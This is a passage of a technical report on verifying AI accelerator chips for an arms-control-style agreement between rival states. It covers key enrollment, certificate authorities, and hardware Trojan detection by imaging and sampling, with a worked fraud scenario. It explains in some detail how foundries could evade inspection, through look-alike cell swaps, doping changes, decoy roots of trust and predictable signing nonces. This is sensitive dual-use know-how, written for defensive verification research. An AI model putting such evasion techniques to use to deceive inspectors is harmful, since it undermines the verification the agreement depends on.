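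2. CITADEL collects a PUF response from each of N blocks, holding the other blocks inactive so that they cannot eavesdrop.
3. It calculates ChipID = SHA-256(PUF₁ ⊕ PUF₂ ⊕ … ⊕ PUF_N). The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function.
4. It encrypts the ChipID and the chip's current stage of life with a key that the HSM generated, and sends them to the registry.
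5. If the registry already contains that ChipID, it ends the procedure. Otherwise it records the chip and refuses any later attempt to register it.
6. CITADEL registers the identities of the individual blocks, and the HSM moves the chip on to the packaging stage.

If a counterfeit registered first, the registry would reject the genuine chip in step 5, which would at least alert someone to the fraud.

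CITADEL relies heavily on the HSM, which Raj and colleagues compare to a cash machine that an attacker may destroy but cannot corrupt. Two rival states would have to agree on who builds the HSMs, but that may be easier than agreeing on a fab, because a plant needs only a modest number of HSMs and each side could take some apart. Like COMA, CITADEL assumes that the PUFs and surrounding circuits match the design. This version's threat model excludes malicious implants, which the researchers say would require an additional countermeasure.

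Azar and colleagues tested COMA on a small programmable chip, and Raj and colleagues estimated CITADEL's size and power use with design software, but neither team tried its protocol in a hostile factory.

### Who signs the certificates?

The simplest protection against false certificates is to require two for each chip, one from each state. The states can also use a threshold signature, which divides one signing key into n shares so that any k holders can sign together but fewer cannot. If both states must sign, either can block every new chip by refusing. A two-of-three rule with a neutral third party removes this veto, but then the third party and one state could enroll chips over the other state's objection. In either case, a signature gives little protection if the signer saw only a public key on a screen and never the chip.

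Current designs allow a second signer. CHIPS Alliance lets owners decide which of the chip's certificates to trust and endorse those certificates with their own authority. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* also allows an owner's authority to endorse the chip, and calls for the owner to keep a registry for handling revocations by the manufacturer. An inspecting side could use these features without replacing the manufacturer's certificates.

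**A public log** would stop the authority from issuing certificates in secret. Web browsers already rely on such logs for website certificates. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole list. In a log of a million chips, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular certificate is included. The two states can compare the final hash to confirm that they have seen the same list, and an auditor can confirm that later versions only add entries. A false certificate could still enter the log, but everyone could see it and ask to inspect the chip. A fully public log would reveal how many chips each state has, so governments might insist on restricting access.

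Flashbots proposes a public registry in which sellers, inspectors and buyers sign up in advance. A random draw would assign chips to inspectors, and some chips that pass would go to a second inspector. A manufacturer would then have difficulty steering false chips to a friendly inspector.

**A witnessed ceremony** can protect the authority's own signing key. The best-known example is the ceremony for the key at the top of the internet's domain name system. About four times a year, staff of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, meet outside witnesses at a secure site in the United States to use the key. The key stays inside an HSM, which operates only when at least three of seven cardholders from the internet community take part. Everyone follows a published script, and ICANN streams and records the event.

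Rival states could adopt much of this for the registry's root key, with their own officials as cardholders. Both sides would need to trust the HSM, which could contain a Trojan. A ceremony also suits a key that is used a few times a year, but it is much less suited to a production line that enrolls thousands of chips a day, so a machine would have to issue the routine certificates. Both sides would need to watch that machine as well as the ceremony.

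Revocation limits the damage when someone copies a key. The registry stops accepting the old identity, but the chip may have no way to get a new one. Caliptra's factory identity is permanent, which is partly why CHIPS Alliance created field entropy. An owner can add new field entropy values until the four slots are full, and each one gives the chip a new second identity.

CHIPS Alliance provides no general revocation service for these second identities. An owner must either keep a list of accepted certificates or revoke an authority higher in the chain. The list would suit an agreement, since the states need a list of declared chips anyway. Revoking a factory's authority could disqualify all the chips it had certified, and thousands of a state's accelerators might suddenly no longer count as declared. The agreement would have to settle in advance who could order this and how quickly the chips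 could be re-enrolled.

Re-enrollment also gives a cheat another chance to substitute a key. CHIPS Alliance advises owners not to accept a new second identity based on the factory identity alone, unless the chip goes through full onboarding again. Inspectors would therefore need to have the chip in front of them. Repairs need similar care, because Caliptra's repair state reopens access for testing and debugging. In Raj and colleagues' design, the registry records when a chip leaves service, and CITADEL erases its keys at the end of its life. An agreement could require a registry record that the old chip has left service before its replacement is enrolled.

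### What companies do today

Manufacturers sometimes have good commercial reasons to keep a copy of a chip's secret. Intel injects a provisioning secret into each SGX processor, then uses it to recognise the processor later and give it new attestation keys after a security flaw. A second fused secret in the processor protects users' stored data, and Intel says it keeps no copy of that one. The standard for TPMs, the small security chips found in most business computers, lets the maker either inject the initial secret or have the chip generate it.

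| Design | Source of the factory secret | Who normally certifies the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Injected by Intel | Intel |
| TPM | Injected or generated on the chip | The TPM's maker |
| NVIDIA H100 | Burned into fuses, probably after generation outside the chip | NVIDIA |
| Apple Secure Enclave | Generated on the chip | Apple |
| Caliptra 2.0 | Injected or generated on the chip | The vendor, or the buyer on delivery |
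| OpenTitan | Injected or generated on the chip | The chip's maker; the owner can add an endorsement |

On-chip generation is therefore an established commercial method, and an agreement could reasonably require it for new accelerators. Inspectors would need to know whether the factory generated keys on the chip or injected them, and to see the process in operation. Asking the manufacturer whether its product uses Caliptra or a TPM would not be enough, because both permit injection.

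None of these companies lets a rival government contribute to the key or veto certificates. Those parts of the scheme would be new, though the individual techniques are familiar.

### An honest key in a dishonest chip

A key can also leak long after a flawless enrollment. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from types of processor already in service, and Bellemare considers it reasonable to assume that someone with physical access to an SGX processor could do so. The inspected state has physical access to its chips for years. Some extraction methods take a chip offline for several hours and probably destroy it, so Flashbots suggests sending chips random challenges every few minutes or hours. A missed reply would be a warning, although a network fault could also cause a missed reply. Frequent challenges would not reveal an attack that leaves the chip running, and they could help an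 attacker who learns about the key by measuring the chip each time it signs.

A more basic limit of the safeguards during enrollment is that they cannot show whether a circuit was built as designed. If it was, they can stop people from copying its key. But a chip with a substituted PUF or a weakened random number generator can also complete every step, receive both states' signatures and appear in the public log.

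Even the check that Q = C + S + V proves only that the chip used all three values. The common elliptic-curve signature scheme needs a fresh secret number for each signature, and anyone who knows that number can calculate the private key from the signature. A chip with a backdoor could generate numbers that the foundry can predict. The foundry could then calculate the key from a single signed reply to an inspector, and the signature would still be valid.

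Bellemare reaches the same conclusion about PUFs, which help protect a key but do not prove that the manufacturer built the rest of the chip as designed. One possible exception is a PUF that derives its key from the entire circuit, so that any alteration changes the key. This is still a research idea for an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors. It would also need a trustworthy first measurement, because a chip that contained a Trojan from the start would enroll with a key derived from the altered circuit.

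## Can finished chips be checked against the agreed design?

Enrollment cannot expose a backdoor in the circuit, so the inspecting side would want to examine the silicon itself. Inspectors have to show that the manufactured chip matches the reference design, the description of the chip that both states have accepted. They also have to show that the reference design contains no backdoor. If an honest foundry had faithfully reproduced a designer's flaw, inspectors would find no discrepancy even with a perfect microscope.

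Most of the experimental evidence concerns the match between silicon and layout.

### Taking a chip apart

The most detailed method, delayering, destroys the chip. A laboratory opens the package, removes the chip's layers one at a time and photographs each with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and forms an image from the electrons that return. Software then joins thousands of these small images into a map. The layers are thin and contain several materials, which makes it difficult to expose one evenly, so laboratories combine chemical and mechanical polishing, according to ASM International. Removing material with an ion beam is generally slower, but laboratories can then examine the surface without moving the sample.

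Examiners can save work by examining the transistors directly. Most digital circuits consist of standard cells, small ready-made blocks of transistors that each perform a simple logical operation. These cells sit at the bottom of the chip, so removing the silicon from the back exposes them all without disturbing the wiring above.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) used this approach to test whether examiners could find alterations without knowing where to look. They had four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations, where a smaller number means a denser circuit. Moos had designed the chips for his doctoral research, so the team also had the layouts. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), the team could not alter finished chips, so it changed the design files instead. If a file showed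 a NAND gate where the chip contained a NOR gate, the chip looked as though a foundry had replaced one with the other.

Each chip had ten such discrepancies. Four looked like logic cells added where the design had only filler, and six looked like replaced cells. The examiners milled and etched away the back of each chip, photographed it, and used software to line up the pictures with the design file and crop an image of every cell. In places that should have held filler, the software searched for vias, small vertical connections that show up as bright dots. It compared each logic cell with a reference picture of a cell with the same label.

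| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

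The examiners found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, the closest of the four to a modern accelerator. There were 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, which a small team could check by hand. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair could hide a whole row, and the researchers expected a clean room and a better microscope to help.

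### Cells that look alike

Better images would solve only part of the problem. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images to find out whether the misses came from poor image quality or from the cells themselves. They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias, combining 50 examples of each to remove noise. Their software then flagged a cell if its image matched another type better than the type named in the design.

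This method found all six replaced cells on the 28 nm chip and raised 91 false alarms, compared with 343 from the earlier software. It did much worse on the 65 nm chip, where it mistook bright specks for vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms. Ruhr University's researchers had hoped that machine learning would catch the changes they missed, but this geometric comparison, run on a laptop, was enough.

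But all four cell libraries contained pairs of cells that do different things but look almost the same. In the 28 nm library, five pairs had identical via patterns. Most of the pairs are opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it. On average, cells in the 28 nm library also resembled each other more than those in the older libraries. Dorschel and colleagues predict that the problem will get worse as features shrink, though they had no newer chip to test.

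Two or three such swaps can be enough to do serious damage. The researchers swapped two cells in the 28 nm version of a small processor's design and three in the 65 nm version. They did not manufacture the altered chips, but in simulation the processor gave every program the highest level of privilege, which would include access to stored keys. The wiring needed no changes, so the swapped cells would have been the only trace in the layout.

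Designers can prevent these particular swaps with little effect on the chip's area or power use. Dorschel and colleagues told the layout software to avoid the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, which increased the 28 nm design's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A foundry could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. An agreement could reasonably require this restriction for the root of trust, as long as the states settle on it before the designers finish the layout.

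Other layout defences have proved less complete. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to harden layouts for a 7 nm process against three expert attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

A state that controls a foundry could do much more than swap cells. Dorschel and colleagues consider only swaps within the foundry's normal cell library, and they concede that "no practical defenses are feasible" against an attacker with essentially no restrictions. The library is also a weak point, because the foundry usually supplies it. Puschner and colleagues took their reference pictures from the chip they were examining, so if a foundry had altered every copy of one type of cell, the altered version would have become the reference. To catch this, inspectors would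 need drawings of each cell that both sides had checked beforehand.

### Changes in doping

Becker and colleagues' doping attack doesn't change the shapes of the cells, so via patterns cannot reveal it. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, showed that an electron microscope can detect it. They polished a test chip down to the contact layer, where small metal plugs meet the transistors. The microscope's beam leaves the surface positively charged, and electrons flow in through the silicon to replace those lost. The doping under each plug determines how easily the electrons flow, and plugs with a better supply look brighter, an effect called passive voltage contrast.

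A transistor region can have either of two types of doping, and so can the area around it, which makes four combinations. The microscope distinguished all four, but only at about four times the magnification that the wiring layers need, so each picture covers a sixteenth of the area. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that 77 pictures at the lower magnification would cover one AES encryption circuit, so the full check could take more than 1,200 pictures.

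Their chip came from the 180 nm generation, which is decades old. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues used voltage contrast on a 40 nm chip to read data from its permanent memory. The equipment is also improving. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) presents a machine that removes layers and takes the pictures without exposing the sample to air, which would contaminate it. Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025), a trade magazine, shows a microscope resolving features in the lowest metal layer of a 10 nm device, over a field of 64 by 50 micrometres. None of this work was a blind search for a hidden doping change in a modern chip, so it gives no detection rate that inspectors could rely on.

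### Inspection that leaves the chip working

Delayering destroys the chip it examines, so inspectors have to infer the state of the others. They can examine the chip in the rack itself with infrared light, because silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nm. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes photographing chips through their backs with a modified digital camera, infrared lamps and exposures of a few seconds. The chip can stay on its circuit board, but the back of the silicon must be exposed, as it is in many of the packages that high-performance chips use.

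Huang's sharpest pictures had a resolution of about one micrometre, and a typical logic gate on a 28 nm chip is only 0.8 micrometres tall, so infrared imaging can't reveal a swapped cell. It can show the number and size of memory blocks and other large units, even on sub-10 nm chips, so it would expose a chip with a substantially different layout.

**X-rays** can resolve much finer detail. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* reports a three-dimensional image of part of a commercial 7 nm chip. The method reconstructs the structure from the way X-rays scatter as the sample turns. It needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Collecting the data for one image takes 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). An upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory cut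 that to an hour.

Such an image covers a tiny volume. The team measured 14,000 resolution elements per second, or about 2 billion in 40 hours. If each element is a cube 4 nm wide, together they form a cube about 5 micrometres wide. Imaging a root of trust the size of Caliptra, a quarter of a square millimetre, to a depth of 5 micrometres would require around 10,000 of these larger cubes, which would take 45 years at the current speed and just over a year at the faster one. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, say that such methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They plan to save time and reduce radiation damage by using the fact that chips are made of flat layers.

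Laboratory X-ray machines are easier to get but produce coarser images. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that one such machine, fitted with a new detector, imaged 160 nm features in a region that had taken about 240 hours to image with its previous detector. That resolution is enough to show some of a chip's wiring but not its transistors.

**Electrical tests** are quick enough to run on every chip, but they are poor at finding small changes. A Trojan activated by a rare trigger will behave normally in any realistic set of tests. Examiners can also check a chip's power use for signs of extra circuitry. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the typical detection limit at Trojans a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the whole design. A Trojan of a few million transistors could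 therefore go unnoticed on an accelerator with 50 billion. Designers can add circuits to detect tampering, but a dishonest foundry can alter those too.

| Method | Finest detail | Time | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy from the back | Individual cells at 28 nm | 36 hours for about 1 mm² | No |
| Voltage contrast | Type of doping at 180 nm | Up to 16 times as many pictures as a wiring layer | No |
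| Infrared | About 1 micrometre | Seconds per picture | Yes |
| Synchrotron X-rays | 4 nm | 40 hours for a cube about 5 micrometres wide | Yes, with some risk of radiation damage |
| Laboratory X-rays | 160 nm | About 240 hours for one small region with an older detector | Yes |
| Power measurement | About 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 of the circuit | Short enough to test every chip | Yes |

Only the slow methods can reveal a small Trojan. At the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved on their 28 nm chip, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph the H100's processor, which covers roughly 800 square millimetres. The H100's smaller features also call for higher magnification, which would take even longer. A laboratory with many microscopes could finish sooner but could not do this routinely. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*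 (2026) finds the same difficulty in ordinary commerce, where companies usually reserve the strongest methods for small samples and parts they already suspect.

### How many chips to open

Suppose a foundry has altered a fraction f of the chips in a large batch, and imaging misses the alteration in a share m of the altered chips it examines. A randomly chosen chip then has a probability f(1 − m) of exposing the fraud. The probability that n random chips include at least one detection is

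P = 1 − (1 − f(1 − m))ⁿ

| Share of chips altered (f) | Share missed by imaging (m) | Chips needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 5 |
| 100% | 90% | 29 |
| 1% | 0% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 2,995 |

Circuit changes usually affect a whole production run, so examining a handful of chips from each set of masks could be enough to detect them. But finding a change that affects only 1% of chips would require destroying hundreds of expensive accelerators.

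The formula assumes that misses are independent. This is reasonable when dust hides the alteration, because dust falls in a different place on every sample. But if the foundry swaps one cell for another that looks identical, examiners will miss the swap in every chip, including the 598th. If there is a 50% chance that the foundry chose a change the microscope cannot show, no number of samples will raise the probability of detection above 50%. To detect an alteration made to every chip, inspectors should therefore spend their money on better imaging of a few chips.

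Repeated samples do help with false alarms, because a change in the masks appears at the same position on every chip in the run and a speck of dust doesn't. Examiners could discard most of the 360 false alarms on a chip like the 28 nm one by checking the same positions on a second sample. They could not do this if they suspected the foundry had altered only a few chips.

The inspecting side must also ensure the samples are random. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors name chips by their unique identifiers, at data centres, in storage or soon after production, and that the operator then hand over those chips. If inspectors named them before manufacture, the foundry could make sure those chips matched the agreed design. The registry should revoke the keys of any enrolled chip that goes to the laboratory, because equipment that can reveal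 a circuit may also be able to read the chip's stored data.

### Checking only the root of trust

Inspectors could avoid most of the work by examining only the part of the chip that creates and holds the key. At the speed of the 28 nm experiment, photographing a block the size of Caliptra would take about nine hours. That block would contain the random number generator or PUF, the key storage and the signing circuit, so examining it closely could expose both a weakened generator and a substituted PUF. Inspectors would also have time to take the extra pictures needed to search for doping changes.

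Not every accelerator has such a compact block. Baker and colleagues note that leading AI chips, including NVIDIA's, lack a dedicated hardware security module. NVIDIA's GPUs use a processor with a wider range of functions, so examiners would have to check more circuitry, and it would be less clear where that circuitry ends. Designers could give a new accelerator a separate block laid out for inspection, but this would not help with the millions of chips already in use.

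The foundry could also build the agreed root of trust exactly as drawn, as a decoy for the microscope, and have another circuit elsewhere on the chip answer the inspectors' challenges. If the hidden circuit also supplied the public key at enrollment, its signatures would match the registry. Huang describes a similar trick, in which extra circuitry gives the correct answers to a chip's self-tests.

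To rule out a decoy, examiners would have to trace the wires from the root of trust to the fuses, processors and external connections, and confirm that nothing else can intercept or replace its messages. This is more work than photographing one block because the wires run across the chip and through several layers.

Infrared pictures of the rest of the chip might expose a large hidden circuit, but the circuit need not be large. Sugawara and colleagues' example of an AES core has about 15,000 gates, or some 60,000 transistors. According to the Swiss government's *New X-ray world record*, advanced chips can hold more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, the AES core would fit in a square 25 micrometres wide, less than a millionth of the H100's area. A circuit for elliptic-curve signatures could be several times larger and still be far too small for power measurements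 to find. Another processor already on the chip might even be able to run the signing software without an added circuit.

Huang suggests making a decoy harder to build by mixing data from the chip's normal operation into its self-test. A Trojan would then need more memory to produce the right answers, and a designer could increase the memory needed until the Trojan was large enough to see in infrared. Huang estimates that a few bits would be enough at 28 nm and that newer generations would need more. Nobody has shown that this works on an accelerator, where a small addition is much easier to hide.

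Other parts of the accelerator can also make an uncompromised root of trust give misleading results. If the circuit that loads firmware sends the root of trust one copy to measure and the processor a different copy to run, the root of trust will sign an accurate measurement of software that isn't running. The inspecting side can establish that the key is sound by examining the root of trust, but it also relies on the connections that carry the measurements.

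### Checking the design itself

All these comparisons need a trustworthy reference design. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of backdoors, and Dorschel and colleagues also exclude dishonest employees of the design company, corrupted design software and malicious blocks from other firms. An inspecting side that suspects the designer has to consider these threats.

Checking would have to begin with the design's source code. Reviewers can read it, simulate it and apply formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit has a given property for every possible input. They might prove, for example, that no sequence of commands can make the chip output its private key. The proof covers only the properties someone thought to state. It also applies only to the code, so each side would need its own software to confirm that the final layout performs the same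 functions as the code.

AI can take over some of this work. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys methods for doing so and uses an AI accelerator as its case study. Related tools identify the parts of a design that need protection and trace where secret information could flow. They could let a small team review far more code than it could read, and each state could run its own tools without relying on the other's experts. But failing to find a backdoor does not prove that there is none, and a hostile designer could test one against the same tools before submitting the design.

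Getting access to the design is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the effort of checking it. An accelerator's design is among its maker's most valuable secrets, and under an agreement the reviewers could include experts from a rival state. *BlindMarket* (2026) notes that formal verification normally requires a design's owner to show it to the person checking it, who could then steal it. The paper proposes a cryptographic method that lets a buyer verify a licensed block before seeing it, and says that poor scalability has limited earlier techniques.

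Publishing the root of trust's design avoids the problem for that part of the chip. Bellemare recommends combining open-source hardware with imaging, so that anyone can read the design and compare it with a sample. OpenTitan and Caliptra already make this possible in principle. The rest of the accelerator, where a decoy would be, would probably stay secret.

### Combining the checks

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the countermeasures available from design through manufacturing and finds that none provides enough protection alone. It recommends several layers of checks, with the most demanding reserved for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would do the most harm. It also suggests neutral verification authorities and ways of sharing data that protect companies' secrets.

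Their advice fits the evidence from imaging. For accelerators, inspectors could run power tests on every chip, take infrared images of many, and delayer the root of trust and its connections on a few from each set of masks. To escape detection, a foundry would then have to avoid both changes large enough to show in infrared and small changes in the few areas examined under the microscope.

Adding more checks helps little if they all miss the same change. A doping change in the random number generator would probably escape power tests, infrared imaging and ordinary images of the cells. Of the methods here, only voltage-contrast imaging is likely to find it, and Sugawara and colleagues tested that method on a 180 nm chip they had built for the purpose.

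## What can be trusted if the inspected state makes its own chips?

Keys and circuits are hardest to check when one government can direct the designer, the foundry, the packaging house and the certificate authority. Baker and colleagues argue that hardware needs the strongest protection when the inspected state operates it and the inspecting side distrusts the companies that supplied it. Domestically made accelerators meet both conditions. Comparing the companies' records would not help, because the government could tell them all to keep matching false records.

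### When the designer is dishonest

If the designer may misuse its firmware key or its copies of the chips' identity keys, Baker and colleagues propose revoking those keys. Cryptographic systems already do this routinely. But a chip can stop accepting its designer's firmware key only if the designer built in a way to replace it, and a key fixed in read-only memory may be permanent.

Hidden features in the claimed design are much harder to deal with. Reviewers have to search the design code for backdoors and show that the code and the layout describe the same circuit. They could run the design software again and compare the new layout with the declared one, but the software may produce a different layout each time, and a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. They could also work backwards from photographs of the chip to a list of its gates and connections, as companies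 do in patent disputes. Baker and colleagues list the comparison of a scanned layout with its design code as an open research problem. Most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no work in early 2025.

To avoid relying on the designer's list of approved firmware hashes, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides simulate the chip starting up with compliant firmware, on a machine that keeps each side's secrets from the other, and record the resulting hashes. But such a machine protects secrets only if both sides already have reasons to trust its hardware, and two rivals may not have a machine they both trust. Making the firmware public would avoid most of this difficulty, because each side could compile the code on its own computers and check that the hashes agree, as long as the same code always compiles to the same file.

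The first software to run reports on itself, so examiners may have to open a chip and read that software directly from its memory.

A designer could also understate a chip's performance. If an accelerator does 25% more work per hour than its designer declares, 100,000 declared chips do the work of 125,000, with no hidden chips for inspectors to find. Inspectors could already compare the accelerator's speed with that of a known chip, but this sets only a lower limit, since the accelerator could be designed to slow down when it detects a test. For an upper limit, Baker and colleagues propose counting the arithmetic circuits under a microscope and measuring the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. This needs the same slow laboratory work as a search for Trojans, although large repeated blocks of arithmetic circuits should be easier to recognise than one swapped cell.

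The approved firmware must also stay in place between checks. One proposal is a permanent counter that counts every clock cycle the chip spends running unapproved firmware. Another is to look for interruptions with electricity meters outside the chip. The meters would be easier to trust, because a dishonest chip designer would also have designed the counter.

### Who makes China's accelerators?

Chinese companies will ship about 2.12 million high-end data-centre accelerators in 2026, and Huawei will account for more than half of its home market, according to DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026*. The foundry SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 950PR on a process comparable to other companies' 7 nm generation, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators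 in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Its breakdown shows how many of them depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor:

| Accelerator | Estimated units in 2026 | Processor dies | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | SMIC | Slower memory, possibly from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Many reportedly from TSMC | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and smuggled HBM |
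| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | SMIC | Chinese HBM for 240,000 and smuggled HBM for 80,000 |

On these figures, about a third of Huawei's accelerators contain foreign memory. A government that declared the origin of every part would have to admit to the smuggling. Inspectors would also struggle to compare memory deliveries with the number of accelerators, because they would not know whose deliveries to count. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei ships HBM under its own name without saying who makes it.

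The mixture also affects sampling, because TSMC and SMIC use different masks. Finding no Trojan in a 910C would be no evidence about a 950DT. Each package also contains several dies, and inspectors would need a reference design for each type of die. The 950PR, for example, appears to have two processor dies and separate dies for input and output.

### Why would China distrust an American chip?

The United States is moving towards domestic production too. TSMC is a Taiwanese company, but American law applies to its plants near Phoenix, Arizona. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first plant was increasing its output of 4 nm chips in July 2026. That month TSMC also made some of the first GB300 accelerators there for NVIDIA, but had to fly them to Taiwan for packaging, according to *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based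 Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026).

The second plant should begin volume production of 3 nm chips in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). NVIDIA's newer Rubin accelerators use a 3 nm process, so Arizona is unlikely to make them in volume before then. TSMC began building its fifth plant at the site on 4 December 2026. The site should eventually have twelve plants, including at least two for packaging, according to Deutscher's *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (2026). An accelerator could then go from wafer to finished package without leaving the United States.

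A Chinese inspector would have much the same reasons to distrust that accelerator as an American inspector would have to distrust one from SMIC. NVIDIA designs it, signs its firmware and certifies its key, and the American government has authority over both NVIDIA and the plant. President Trump has staked his economic policy on growth in AI, according to PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026), and he attended the groundbreaking. Baker and colleagues mention the US Department of Defense's Trusted Foundry Program as a possible source of chips that a verifier can trust, but a Chinese inspector might see it as a sign that American foundries work closely with the military.

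China would also have to worry about small errors in counting NVIDIA's chips, because NVIDIA's output is so much larger than Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA will ship 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, with as much computing power as 23 million H100s, while Huawei's output will equal 880,000 H100s. If 1% of NVIDIA's computing power went missing, that would be about 230,000 H100s, or roughly a quarter of Huawei's production for the year. Much of NVIDIA's output still comes from Taiwan and goes to customers outside the United States, but each new plant in Arizona puts more of it under the U.S. government's control.

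### A batch of 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a state declares 100,000 domestically made accelerators, listing a serial number, public key, location and rated performance for each. It has also committed four frauds. The foundry recorded 12,000 working chips as scrap and sent them to a secret site. On the declared list, 5,000 entries are for chips that don't exist, and their keys are stored on a server. The factory kept copies of the keys in the 95,000 real listed chips. And the foundry altered the masks so that every chip's random number generator is predictable.

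| Fraud | Declarations alone | Late enrollment added | Random samples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 hidden chips | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| 5,000 entries without chips | Not exposed | Exposed, or filled with hidden chips | No further effect |
| Copied factory keys | Not exposed | Copies no longer work | No further effect |
| Predictable generator | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed if the microscope can show the change |

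With declarations alone, the inspecting side can send a challenge to every entry and receive 100,000 valid replies, which show that someone controls 100,000 keys. It also has a detailed statement that a witness or the discovery of a hidden chip could later contradict.

Outside estimates of production are too rough to reveal the missing chips. Epoch AI relies on other analysts for its count of Huawei's chips, and it starts from the company's own annual report for Cambricon, another Chinese designer. If Huawei accounts for only slightly more than half of the shipments DIGITIMES expects, it will ship about 1.1 million accelerators, some 400,000 fewer than Epoch AI's estimate. An error that large, more than thirty times the 12,000 missing chips, could conceal them.

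Production capacity is an equally poor guide. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and says Huawei is building its own fabs. An Ascend 950 has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and a standard wafer fits around 140 such dies. If half of the dies work, 100,000 accelerators take about 2,900 wafers, less than 5% of SMIC's monthly capacity. The 12,000 hidden chips take about 340 wafers, or roughly four hours of production.

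Suppose the agreement requires late enrollment, so the state must bring every chip to a site where inspectors watch it generate a new key. Only 95,000 chips arrive. The state can admit that the other 5,000 entries are false, or bring 5,000 chips from the secret site, leaving 7,000 there. The copied factory keys become useless because the registry now accepts only the new keys.

Inspectors would need to mark each chip as it passed, or the state could bring the same one back under a second serial number. They should also make each chip perform a demanding calculation. Otherwise the state could put a cheap processor in an accelerator's package and keep the real accelerator for itself. If each chip took five minutes, 20 stations would need about 52 eight-hour days to enroll the batch.

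The predictable generator would still expose the new keys, even if the inspecting side adds a secret number to each one. Each signature uses a random number, and if the state can predict that number, it can work out the key from a single signed reply. It could then copy all the new keys without touching the chips again.

Finally, inspectors send a random sample of the enrolled chips to a laboratory. Every chip contains the alteration, so a few would be enough. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping a different copy of the chip down to each layer, which would require up to 100 chips for one complete set of pictures.

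The laboratory has a good chance of finding replaced cells that look different. It could miss a change in doping, and it would find no discrepancy if the weakness was already in the agreed design. Opening more chips would not help in either case. It also would not reveal the hidden chips, because inspectors can sample only chips the state has shown them.

### Is this good enough to accept?

Domestic production frees each state from depending on its rival for chips. A country that imports its accelerators can lose its supply in a crisis, and it may worry that the seller has hidden a way to disable them. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are set to dominate China's market for AI servers as Beijing pushes for self-reliance. But China is giving up a great deal of computing power by relying on its own chips. Three million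 imported H200s, an older NVIDIA model, would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

Each state would also keep control of its factories, which makes the arrangement easier to accept, though it would still have to disclose designs to reviewers. Baker and colleagues point to reports that thieves have already taken much of the leading companies' chip design information, so agreed disclosures may do less additional harm than they appear to.

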